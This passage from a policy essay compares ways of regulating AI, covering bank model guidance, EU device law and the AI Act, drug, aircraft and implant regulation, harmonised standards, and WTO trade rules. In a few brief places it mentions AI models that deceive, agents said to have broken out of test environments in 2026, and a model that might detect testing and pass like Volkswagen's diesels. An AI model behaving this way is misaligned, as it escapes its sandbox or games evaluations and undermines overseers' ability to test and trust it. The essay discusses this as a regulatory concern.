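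Type approval might not have done better. An authority would have examined the system before sale, but it might not have thought to test whether a car would drive between cones to avoid something else. California had the advantage of being able to narrow Waymo's permit quickly, and within days it removed freeways from the permit while letting the service on city streets continue.

### Banks

Bank supervisors oversee the whole institution, including the models it buys. Under American guidance from 2011, banks were supposed to have people independent of a model's builders check its reasoning and compare its predictions with what later happened. This applied to vendors' models too, so a company selling credit-scoring software to a bank had to expect questions. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks' service providers came to rely on the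 guidance as heavily as the banks did, though it was never addressed to the providers.

Three federal agencies replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), still discusses how to validate vendors' products. But it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not the example developer's model.

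Banks' general duties to manage risk still apply when they use generative AI, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. But banks have lost detailed official backing when they ask a supplier for test results. A large bank may get the results anyway because it is a valuable customer, while a small one probably has to accept the developer's standard terms. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents.

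### Two layers of law in Europe

In the EU, both medical-device law and the AI Act would apply to the medication device. Device law requires an independent body to check all but the lowest-risk products. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs this check. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which cover matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The example developer also has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, and those already apply.

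To limit the duplication, the Act lets a device maker put the evidence for both laws in one file and have the same body check it. For cars, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to vehicle law and requires the Commission to take AI safety into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. Once this requirement applies, a manufacturer's request to the example developer will have legal force, though the two companies will still have to negotiate which information and access are necessary.

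Even when the paperwork is in order, a general requirement can mean different things in different industries. Tools that explain an AI system's output may help a doctor decide whether to trust it, but they are of little use in a car that has to brake at once. A single accuracy threshold for all high-risk systems would be too strict for some and too lax for others, so somebody has to set separate thresholds.

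Responsibility is also split. If the medication device starts giving bad advice after a model update, the hospital will probably notice first, and a national authority can act against the manufacturer. But the developer is the one that can repair the model, and the Commission supervises the developer. The Act requires member states to help their authorities coordinate but gives little detail on how. The same update may also raise a separate question under each law about whether the product has changed enough to need a new assessment. The AI Act allows a maker to settle some changes in advance, much as FDA does, but this saves time only if device law treats those changes the same way.

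### Uses, models or companies

These arrangements reflect a dispute about what regulators should target. The argument for regulating uses of AI is that some people already know what tends to go wrong with them. FDA reviewers have seen many diagnostic products, and anyone with a phone can film a robotaxi's mistakes around traffic cones.

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that regulation of frontier AI should not mainly target its use. They argue that some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training, and that users have little ability to detect them. They also expect rules on use to burden far more people than rules on developers would. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments wherever AI materially affected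 access to things like jobs or loans. On their reading, an employer might have needed one for using a language model to draft a job description.

A defender of sector rules can reply that HB 1709 was a general AI law organised by use, and that a rule for medical devices is much narrower. That answers most of the complaint about burden but not the point about training, because testing a model on medication advice won't show whether it can help someone attack a power grid.

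Rules on models address that gap, and they save a hundred device makers from each having to investigate the same model. But it is hard to decide which models to cover. Laws mostly count the operations used in training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think this measure is becoming less reliable. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the $10^{26}$ operations that California's vetoed SB 1047 used as its threshold. The count also leaves out how long a model works on a question after training, which affects its performance. It is also unclear whether to include, for instance, a failed training run or the computing that produced artificial training data.

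Legislators can update a threshold, and the European Commission can designate individual models below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that updating would help but doubt that governments have the expertise to keep up. A law could instead apply once a model shows dangerous abilities, but that would give companies a reason not to look for them.

They would rather regulate the company than the model. A law might cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced general-purpose AI. It could then deal with staff vetting, the protection of secret algorithms and the use of models inside the company, which rules about a model's properties would miss. They compare AI with finance, where a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next. The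 American bank guidance gives their argument some support, because a bank's duties as an institution still covered generative AI when supervisors left it out of their advice on models.

A company might try to avoid regulation by spreading its spending over several subsidiaries. Banking and labour law can already treat linked firms as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because only five to ten American companies are near the frontier. They admit they don't have a very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to developers who spend far less, and argue only that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

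California and New York combine a test of training size and revenue with duties that largely concern the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard a partly model-based trigger with company-wide duties as a possible step towards what they want. But a small developer with a capable, cheaply trained model would fall outside both these laws and a $1 billion spending test. If a manufacturer built that model into a medical device, the FDA would still ask for proof that the device was safe.

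## What has product-safety regulation achieved elsewhere?

Rules for medicines, aircraft, implants and cars have a much longer record than rules for AI. That record includes some serious failures, and it gives an idea of what product regulation could do about a general-purpose model. Until 1962, American law required evidence only that a new drug was safe, not that it worked, and a company could start selling it if the FDA raised no objection in time.

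### Medicines

Disasters led to both of the main American drug laws. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, an untested medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, and the next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The second law followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was inadequate. But the American licensee had already distributed it to nearly 20,000 patients as an experimental drug, which the law allowed with almost no supervision. FDA identified 17 American cases of birth defects linked to it.

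The 1962 amendments tightened control at every stage. A company now had to give FDA a plan before it tested a drug on people, and the agency could change or stop the trial. To sell the drug, the company needed evidence from well-controlled trials that it worked as claimed. FDA also had to approve the drug explicitly, so a company could no longer start selling just because a deadline had passed. Once the drug was on sale, the company had to report harmful effects promptly.

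Congress also had FDA review the drugs it had approved for safety alone since 1938. Panels of outside experts rated about 3,400 formulations, and FDA eventually found about a third of the drugs ineffective. That is good evidence that doctors had been prescribing many medicines that didn't work. The review began in 1966 and was still not quite complete in 1984.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 amendments reduced the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the fall would have happened anyway, he built a statistical model from data before the amendments. It used the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. The model predicted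 about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

He then estimated the benefit. If salesmen had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, doctors should have dropped those drugs as they gained experience, and the drugs' market share should have fallen. But new compounds introduced in 1960–62 held the same average share of their markets after four years as after one, 8.3 per cent. Peltzman concluded that patients had wasted very little money on ineffective drugs. Against this he set the value of the missing drugs to the people who would have bought them, over and above the price. He put that loss at $42 million a year for each year's missing drugs. Because a useful drug stays useful, he treated the loss as permanent and converted it to a single sum at a 10 per cent discount rate:

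$$\frac{\$42\ \text{million}}{0.10} = \$420\ \text{million}$$

After allowing for waste and for changes in demand over time, he estimated the net loss at between $330 million and $400 million for each year's missing drugs. He compared this to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions, and warned readers not to take the estimates too literally.

Critics disputed both halves of Peltzman's calculation. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that he had blamed regulation for everything his model could not explain. Scientists might have used up the easier discoveries. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required, and better science had made safety testing more expensive. To separate these causes from the effect of regulation, they compared the United States with Britain, which did not require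 formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and to about a third in Britain, so the American decline was roughly twice as steep. Their fuller estimates imply that regulation multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. Peltzman probably overstated the effect, but regulation did make new drugs more expensive to develop. The comparison may understate the increase, because Britain also tightened its rules in 1963 and British companies developed drugs with the American market in mind.

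Peltzman's estimate of waste looks weaker, because he judged a drug's worth by its sales, and doctors choose drugs without paying for them or taking them. Seidman points out in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that without large controlled experiments, a doctor generally learns little from experience. Steady sales might show only that doctors hadn't noticed a drug didn't work. However, Peltzman also checked his result against the choices of hospitals and expert panels, which suggested that fewer than a tenth of new drugs were ineffective. The FDA's figure of a third may be higher partly because its review included the many combinations and copies of existing drugs, while Peltzman concentrated on new compounds.

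In Senate hearings in 1973, FDA denied that Americans were missing any valuable medicine, but the following year the head of its drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier statements on the subject. Seidman also describes a bias in the agency's incentives. Congress often held hearings to criticise FDA for approving a drug, but the agency's commissioner could not find any hearing about a failure to approve one. People who would have benefited from a drug that nobody developed don't know who they are, so they can't testify as patients harmed by a bad drug can.

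### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, and each aircraft the manufacturer builds must match that design. The FAA delegates some of the checks to manufacturers under a programme that Congress set up, as Good Morning America explains. At Boeing, employees act as the agency's authorised representatives. They know the design far better than an outsider could, and the FAA would need an enormous staff to duplicate their work.

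Flying on a large airliner is now very safe, partly because of type certification, but also because of pilot training, maintenance rules, air traffic control and careful accident investigation. But the FAA had also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020), two of them crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS had reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

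The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff, who carried out the investigation, also found "inherent conflicts of interest" in the arrangement between Boeing and the agency, according to Business Jet Traveler. In several cases, authorised representatives failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but these never reached the FAA and did not lead to adequate design changes.

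The requirements were also part of the problem, so more honest representatives would not have solved everything. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the plane was "compliant and not safe." Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if the system misfired, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten, and no rule required the company to tell the FAA.

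Regulators around the world had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, but airlines kept flying it after the first crash. Regulators grounded it after the second, and it was still out of service a year later.

### CE marking and the PIP implants

European product law relies more on outside certifiers. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that the law sets essential safety requirements, and the manufacturer puts the letters CE on a product to show that it meets them. For low-risk products, the manufacturer can do this without outside approval. Riskier products need approval from a "notified body", usually a private company, which a member state has judged competent. The manufacturer chooses and pays this body. For high-risk medical devices, the body examines the design and the manufacturer's quality system, then must keep checking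 that the manufacturer follows that system.

The EU developed this approach in the 1980s to help goods move between member states, and manufacturers can now sell a product throughout the EU with one certificate. The approach's effect on safety is harder to establish, because nobody can count the faulty products that manufacturers decided not to submit for certification.

The best-known failure began around 2000, when the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) started filling some of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical gel. It kept the purchases off its books and falsified invoices. Its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never tested an implant or inspected the business records. The fraud came to light in 2010, after the French authorities received information about possible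 problems. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* reports that about 300,000 women in 65 countries were affected. PIP had used the two gels at random, so a woman could find out which one she had only after surgery to remove the implant.

After PIP went bankrupt, victims looked for someone else to sue, and Elisabeth Schmitt claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. Two German courts rejected her claim, and a third asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what a certifier has to do. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. If it has evidence that a device may not comply, however, it must take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's role is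 to protect the people who use the devices, but left national law to decide when they can claim damages.

If a certifier has to act only when it has evidence of a problem, it is unlikely to find that evidence by visiting only by appointment and never checking the company's records. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it with false documents. Schmitt thought that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud, but PIP had falsified invoices too, so a laboratory test of implants bought from clinics would have been a better check. A month before the EU ruling, a court in Toulon had ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 claimants, or €60 million in all. The EU's newer device law requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

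### One approval for many countries

A 1958 agreement lets countries share the work of approving vehicles. Its members write common rules, called UN Regulations, for vehicles and their parts, and each member chooses which ones to apply. A headlamp maker, for example, can take a new lamp to one member country's authority, which tests it and approves it if it meets the regulation. Under the current text, published by the United Nations (2016), every other member that applies the same regulation must then accept the lamp "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". The manufacturer certifies that each lamp it sells is identical to the approved one, and the authority must verify that the factory can keep making lamps that match.

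The agreement also requires a country that finds a faulty product to tell the authority that approved it. If the product breaks the technical requirements, other countries may ban it from sale until the manufacturer corrects the fault. The approving authority must withdraw its approval if the fault isn't corrected within three months, or six if no country objects to an extension. A country can also approve new technology that conflicts with an existing regulation if four-fifths of the members voting agree.

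Countries are still joining the arrangement. Mongolia became a member in June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations*. The arrangement clearly reduces repeat testing, but any effect on road deaths would be hard to separate from the effects of better roads, speed limits and seat belts.

The weakness is that each country depends on how careful foreign authorities are. GlobalAutoRegs records that in 2016 Germany's representative wanted stricter approval procedures because of "recent incidents of non-compliant vehicles and approvals". In September 2015, Volkswagen had admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. An authority in another country that repeated the test would have got the same reassuring result.

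### What these rules needed in order to work

Regulators approve a product on the assumption that the one on sale is the one that was tested. A pill contains the same compound in the pharmacy as in the trial, so slow approval is easier to tolerate for drugs. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the FDA took an average of seven months to approve a new compound in 1962 and 27 months after 1967. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, but a frontier developer may replace its model several times in 27 months. If the example developer had to wait that long, few customers would still want the model by the time it was approved.

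A regulator could reserve full approval for large changes, as the FDA does with some device software, but someone then has to judge which changes are large. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1967 certificate, and the change that proved deadly was a piece of software. A short round of extra training can alter a general-purpose model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

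A model is easier to police than an implant in one respect, because copies of its weights are exact. An inspector can compare digital fingerprints to check that the weights in use are the ones that were tested. A check like that would have exposed PIP's use of industrial silicone. The inspector would need access to the developer's servers, though, because someone using only the online interface can't be sure which model is answering. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the filters and tools around the model.

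Regulators also need a hazard they can measure. Engineers can measure a car's stopping distance, and researchers running a drug trial can count how many patients recover. The 1962 law narrowed the task further by judging a drug's efficacy against the company's own claims. The example developer's model has no such list of claims to test. Testers can check whether it helps with a cyberattack, but they learn little from a good result about uses they haven't thought of.

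Rare failures are difficult even when testers know what to look for. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. The chance that 10,000 test conversations reveal it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1 per cent. If the public has 100 million conversations with the model every day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Testers can automate the work and run far more conversations, but these have to resemble what real users do. A model that could tell when it was under test might also pass in the way Volkswagen's diesels did.

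Peltzman's warning about hidden costs applies to AI too, since a slow approval system would hold back useful models along with dangerous ones. But his method would miss much of the benefit of regulating AI, because he measured what drugs were worth to their buyers. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers harms patients who have never used it, and its sales figures wouldn't reflect that harm.

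When tests miss a problem, regulators depend on reports of harm. Airline crashes are hard to hide, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders. Many women could not find out whether they had a PIP breast implant, because their countries had no adequate registers. A developer that runs its AI model online can keep detailed logs, which give it a fuller record of use than a drug company has. But regulators see those logs only if the law gives them access, and a cyberattack may leave no sign of which model was involved.

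Access also matters before release. PIP's implants and the 737 MAX had both passed the required checks, but the people checking them relied heavily on what the companies chose to show them. Regulators in California and New York are in a similar position because developers there write their own safety frameworks. PIP's history suggests that how well the audits Illinois will require work will depend largely on whether auditors can arrive unannounced and run their own tests.

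AI models differ most from one another in whether their developers can recall them. A developer can withdraw an online model from everyone at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026, or start with a few users and limit what they may do. Seidman describes drug approval as close to an all-or-nothing choice, with almost no control over how doctors use a drug afterwards. The pharmacologist William Wardell wanted the FDA to rely more on releasing drugs and then watching them closely, an approach better suited to online models than to drugs.

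Product-safety regulation does not suit published model weights, because nobody can recall them. Regulators would have to rely on checks before release, when people know least about how others will use the model. The vehicle agreement lets a country keep a faulty product off its market while the foreign authority that approved it deals with the fault, but a ban on sale would do little about a file that people can download free. Once one country lets a developer publish a model's weights, people elsewhere can obtain them even if their own governments would not have approved the release.

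## How do technical standards become binding?

A technical standard gains force when a law refers to it, or when customers, insurers or government buyers refuse to deal with a company that ignores it.

### Who writes them

The main international committee on AI is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up jointly in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, which first agree that a standard is worth writing. Their experts then produce a working draft, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies vote on a nearly final text. The process normally takes about three years.

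Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, created in June 2021. It works in a similar way, but writes some of its standards at the European Commission's request, to support the AI Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published an *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as a set of non-binding principles. NIST also sends experts to international committees, but private bodies write most American standards.

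Employers usually pay the experts who sit on standards committees. Suppose an expert who spends half her time on standards costs €60,000 a year. A frontier developer could easily afford ten. The European Commission said in February 2026 that the European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for standards work, which would pay for six such experts to cover every subject on which Europe writes standards. Groups representing consumers (€1.37 million), the environment (€833,000) and small businesses (€1.65 million) receive more, but the Commission acknowledged that all these groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. The funding has given them some influence, though. The small-business group leads the JTC 21 working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, and the consumer group has experts in every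 working group.

### Certifying a company's procedures

SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs itself. The company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit its own work and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that it does. The company chooses which activities the certificate covers, so the example developer could certify its online service and leave out its research.

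A certificate of this kind covers how a developer manages its work. Good management makes a well-behaved model more likely, but the certifier hasn't tested the model itself. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, yet its agents were among those that broke out of test environments in 2026. The certification didn't rule this out, because the standard sets no limit on how often a model may misbehave.

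Wasi and colleagues make the same distinction with ISO 27001, an older information security standard. It governs how a company manages security, whereas an AI standard would also have to cover what the model does. That is harder to specify because a model can respond differently to the same question. A committee could list 1,000 dangerous requests and cap how many the model may fulfil, but if it published the list, developers could train their models to refuse those requests and little else. If it kept the list secret, companies could not check their models before the official test. A rule requiring someone to investigate each incident goes out of date more slowly, which is one reason committees tend to start with procedures.

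### From voluntary to compulsory

The simplest way to make a standard compulsory is to write it into law, as the FDA did with ISO 13485. Device makers are now legally required to meet the parts it incorporated.

A statute can also reward companies for following a standard without requiring it. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Ignoring these frameworks is not an offence, but a company that does so gives up the defence. The value of the defence depends on how likely the state is to sue.

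Governments can get a similar result through purchasing. Wasi and colleagues cite the "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a program's components. An American executive order and later purchasing requirements made it a de facto condition of selling software to the government, without a treaty. Wasi and colleagues want AI systems to come with a similar file that includes standard measures of bias, energy use and the origin of training data.

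Private companies can be just as demanding. Many already expect software suppliers to hold an ISO 27001 certificate, and a bank could also ask the example developer for ISO/IEC 42001. Insurers can refuse to cover a developer that lacks a certificate, or charge it more. In the 1890s American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on toasters. Those insurers knew fairly well how often bad wiring burned down buildings. Insurers today have much less evidence for pricing the risk that a model will help with a large cyberattack, so they can't easily tell whether a certificate reduces that risk. The largest developers may also be able to do without the insurance.

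### Presumption of conformity

The EU gives standards a more formal role. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate. It leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

If the European Commission is satisfied with a finished standard, it lists the reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the listed standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC limits the presumption to those requirements, so a company that follows a standard on record-keeping is not presumed to meet the requirements on accuracy.

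The standard remains voluntary. A company may use its own methods, but it then has to convince the authorities that those methods are good enough. A large company with a legal department may be willing to do that, but a small manufacturer will probably follow the standard.

Before a standard is listed, the draft normally goes through a public enquiry, in which outsiders can comment, and a formal vote of the national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission checks the final text against criteria that include whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. The European Parliament or a member state can object after listing, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

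The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in a 2016 case about building materials. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people see them. Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, but people strongly objected to paying to read the law.

### Europe's late standards

In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that they also missed the August deadline set in a revised request in June 2025.

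The delay was partly due to problems with the drafts themselves. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also considered whether an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It rejected the idea because the two define "risk" differently. In ISO's management standards, risk means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. A company might therefore score well under the ISO definition even if it profits from a harmful product.

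In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have standards available by the end of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the boards would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

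Several committee members warned that involving fewer people and stages could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that the working groups would still see each draft, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. That answers part of the complaint, but a serious mistake found during the enquiry may still be published, and companies may spend money following a text that the committee is already rewriting.

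The first standard to arrive was EN 18286, on quality management. It was approved in a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

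CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything." The standard mainly helps companies comply with Article 17, so, like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets requirements for how an organisation arranges and documents its work. It can't give a presumption that a particular system is accurate or unbiased.

The standards that deal more directly with a system's behaviour are further behind. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as out for public consultation in July. The drafts on bias and on data quality had not reached that stage, although CMS had listed both subjects as fast-tracked. In late October, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act.

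### A law that waited for its standards

By then the EU had changed the law to allow for the delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start date of the high-risk rules depend on when standards or other compliance aids were ready. The rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that these were ready, with final deadlines in case it never did (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Small firms liked the link to standards. The technology industry association CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates, while telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards arrived. Civil society groups and the consumer organisation BEUC opposed the delay or had concerns about it. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

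The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which legislators adopted in July, gives late standards as one reason for the changes. The dates are now fixed:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone, such as software for recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

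Private committees had thus delayed a public law without refusing to do anything. The delay need not have been deliberate, but under the Commission's original plan, a company with experts on the committee could have gained a few extra months by slowing its work. Fixed dates remove that incentive. However, the duties may now begin before all the standards exist, leaving companies to interpret words like "appropriate" for themselves. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" to replace missing or deficient standards. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance.

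The relevant date for the manufacturer of the example developer's medication device is August 2028. The new law also requires the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those in product laws. A combined standard could save the manufacturer from testing the same thing twice, but the committees must first finish the AI standards it would draw on.

### The code of practice

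The EU has no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. The EU relies instead on a code of practice published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

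The code's signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act. A provider that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and has to show by other means that it complies. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so signing has some value even to a company that later breaks the Act.

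The Commission presents the code as a tool comparable to harmonised standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service points out that only a harmonised standard carries a presumption of conformity. A signatory can use the code as evidence that it has met its duties, but the AI Office doesn't have to presume that it has. The office both promotes the code and enforces the Act, so it is unlikely to penalise a company that follows the code faithfully. The lack of a presumption would matter more in court.

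Parts of the code read much like a management-system standard. Under its eighth commitment, a provider must assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy "risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret this commitment and includes a checklist for dividing the responsibilities. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the code also requires developers of the most capable models to test what those models can do.

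### Who decides what is acceptable

Standards committees have knowledge that legislators lack. Standards have to specify how to log an AI system's decisions or measure its resistance to attack, and most of the people with that expertise work in industry. The Commission defends industry's central role in standard-setting on these grounds, and adds that companies are the main users of the standards.

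The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025 that large technology firms dominate JTC 21. The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence. The Commission holds no official figures, and the committee's platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. An independent expert may be a consultant to a technology company, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients. The number of experts from each group is also a poor guide to who has time to write the drafts.

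Outsiders can't easily check how the standards are drafted, because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the organisations that take part. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission argues that the court's 2024 ruling on access does not cover drafts, because they are not yet law, and that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also declined to apply the strict conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI.

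The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, ruled on the matter on 25 November 2026. The decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Commission's argument about conflicts of interest is reasonable, because a committee without AI companies would write worse standards. But that doesn't justify keeping the public from knowing which companies take part.

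Openness matters most where a technical choice is also a moral one. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications from two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 would repay, and in group B, 30 would. A perfect system approves exactly those 80 people. It makes no mistakes about either group, so it passes a test called equalised odds, which compares error rates. But the ratio of approval rates is

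$$\frac{30/100}{50/100} = 0.6$$

A common test of "disparate impact" requires group B's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times group A's. To pass it, the bank would have to lend to ten people in group B who won't repay, or turn away 13 in group A who would. An engineer can calculate both measures, but the results don't determine which one a bank ought to satisfy.

Wasi and colleagues suggest that developers report at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups, and explain their choice. This would make systems easier to compare without settling what is acceptable. It seems sensible for a committee to define how to measure something and for a legislature or regulator to set the limit. The AI Act doesn't fully separate these tasks, since words like "appropriate" leave some decisions about limits to whoever writes the standard.

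Supporters also say that standards can keep up with technology better than laws. In Europe, however, the first harmonised standard took about 41 months from request to listing, slightly longer than the roughly 39 months the AI Act took from the Commission's proposal to publication. Revisions may take less time now that the committee exists, but frontier models change more quickly than that.

The better argument for standards is that they cross borders. Certifiers in Singapore and Brazil can apply ISO/IEC 42001 to the same company in the same way, without either country copying the other's law. Wasi and colleagues want to extend this to machine-readable files that regulators everywhere could read, though they warn that large companies can capture a standard and use it to keep smaller rivals out. Europe's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 shows how easily a shared standard can fall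 short once a government wants it to protect the public rather than help a company manage itself. The rejection also matters for trade, because WTO members have promised to base their technical regulations on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

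## What does WTO law allow a country to demand of foreign AI?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have made several promises about foreign products, including the promise to use international standards. Which promises apply depends on whether the product is a good or a service. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) adds rules on technical requirements for them. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services.

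### Good or service

A robot is a good, so tariffs can apply to it and a compulsory safety test for it is a technical regulation. A model that customers use online is probably a service. The WTO secretariat's report *Trading with Intelligence* (2024) describes developing and implementing AI as, "at its core, a computer service".

Downloadable weights are harder to classify. A program on a disk has long counted as a good, but WTO members have argued since 1998 over whether the same program becomes a service when it is downloaded. They haven't settled the question or discussed it for AI yet. Many products also combine goods and services, such as a robot that depends on its maker's servers. Benifei (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* that AI affects flows of data as well as goods and services.

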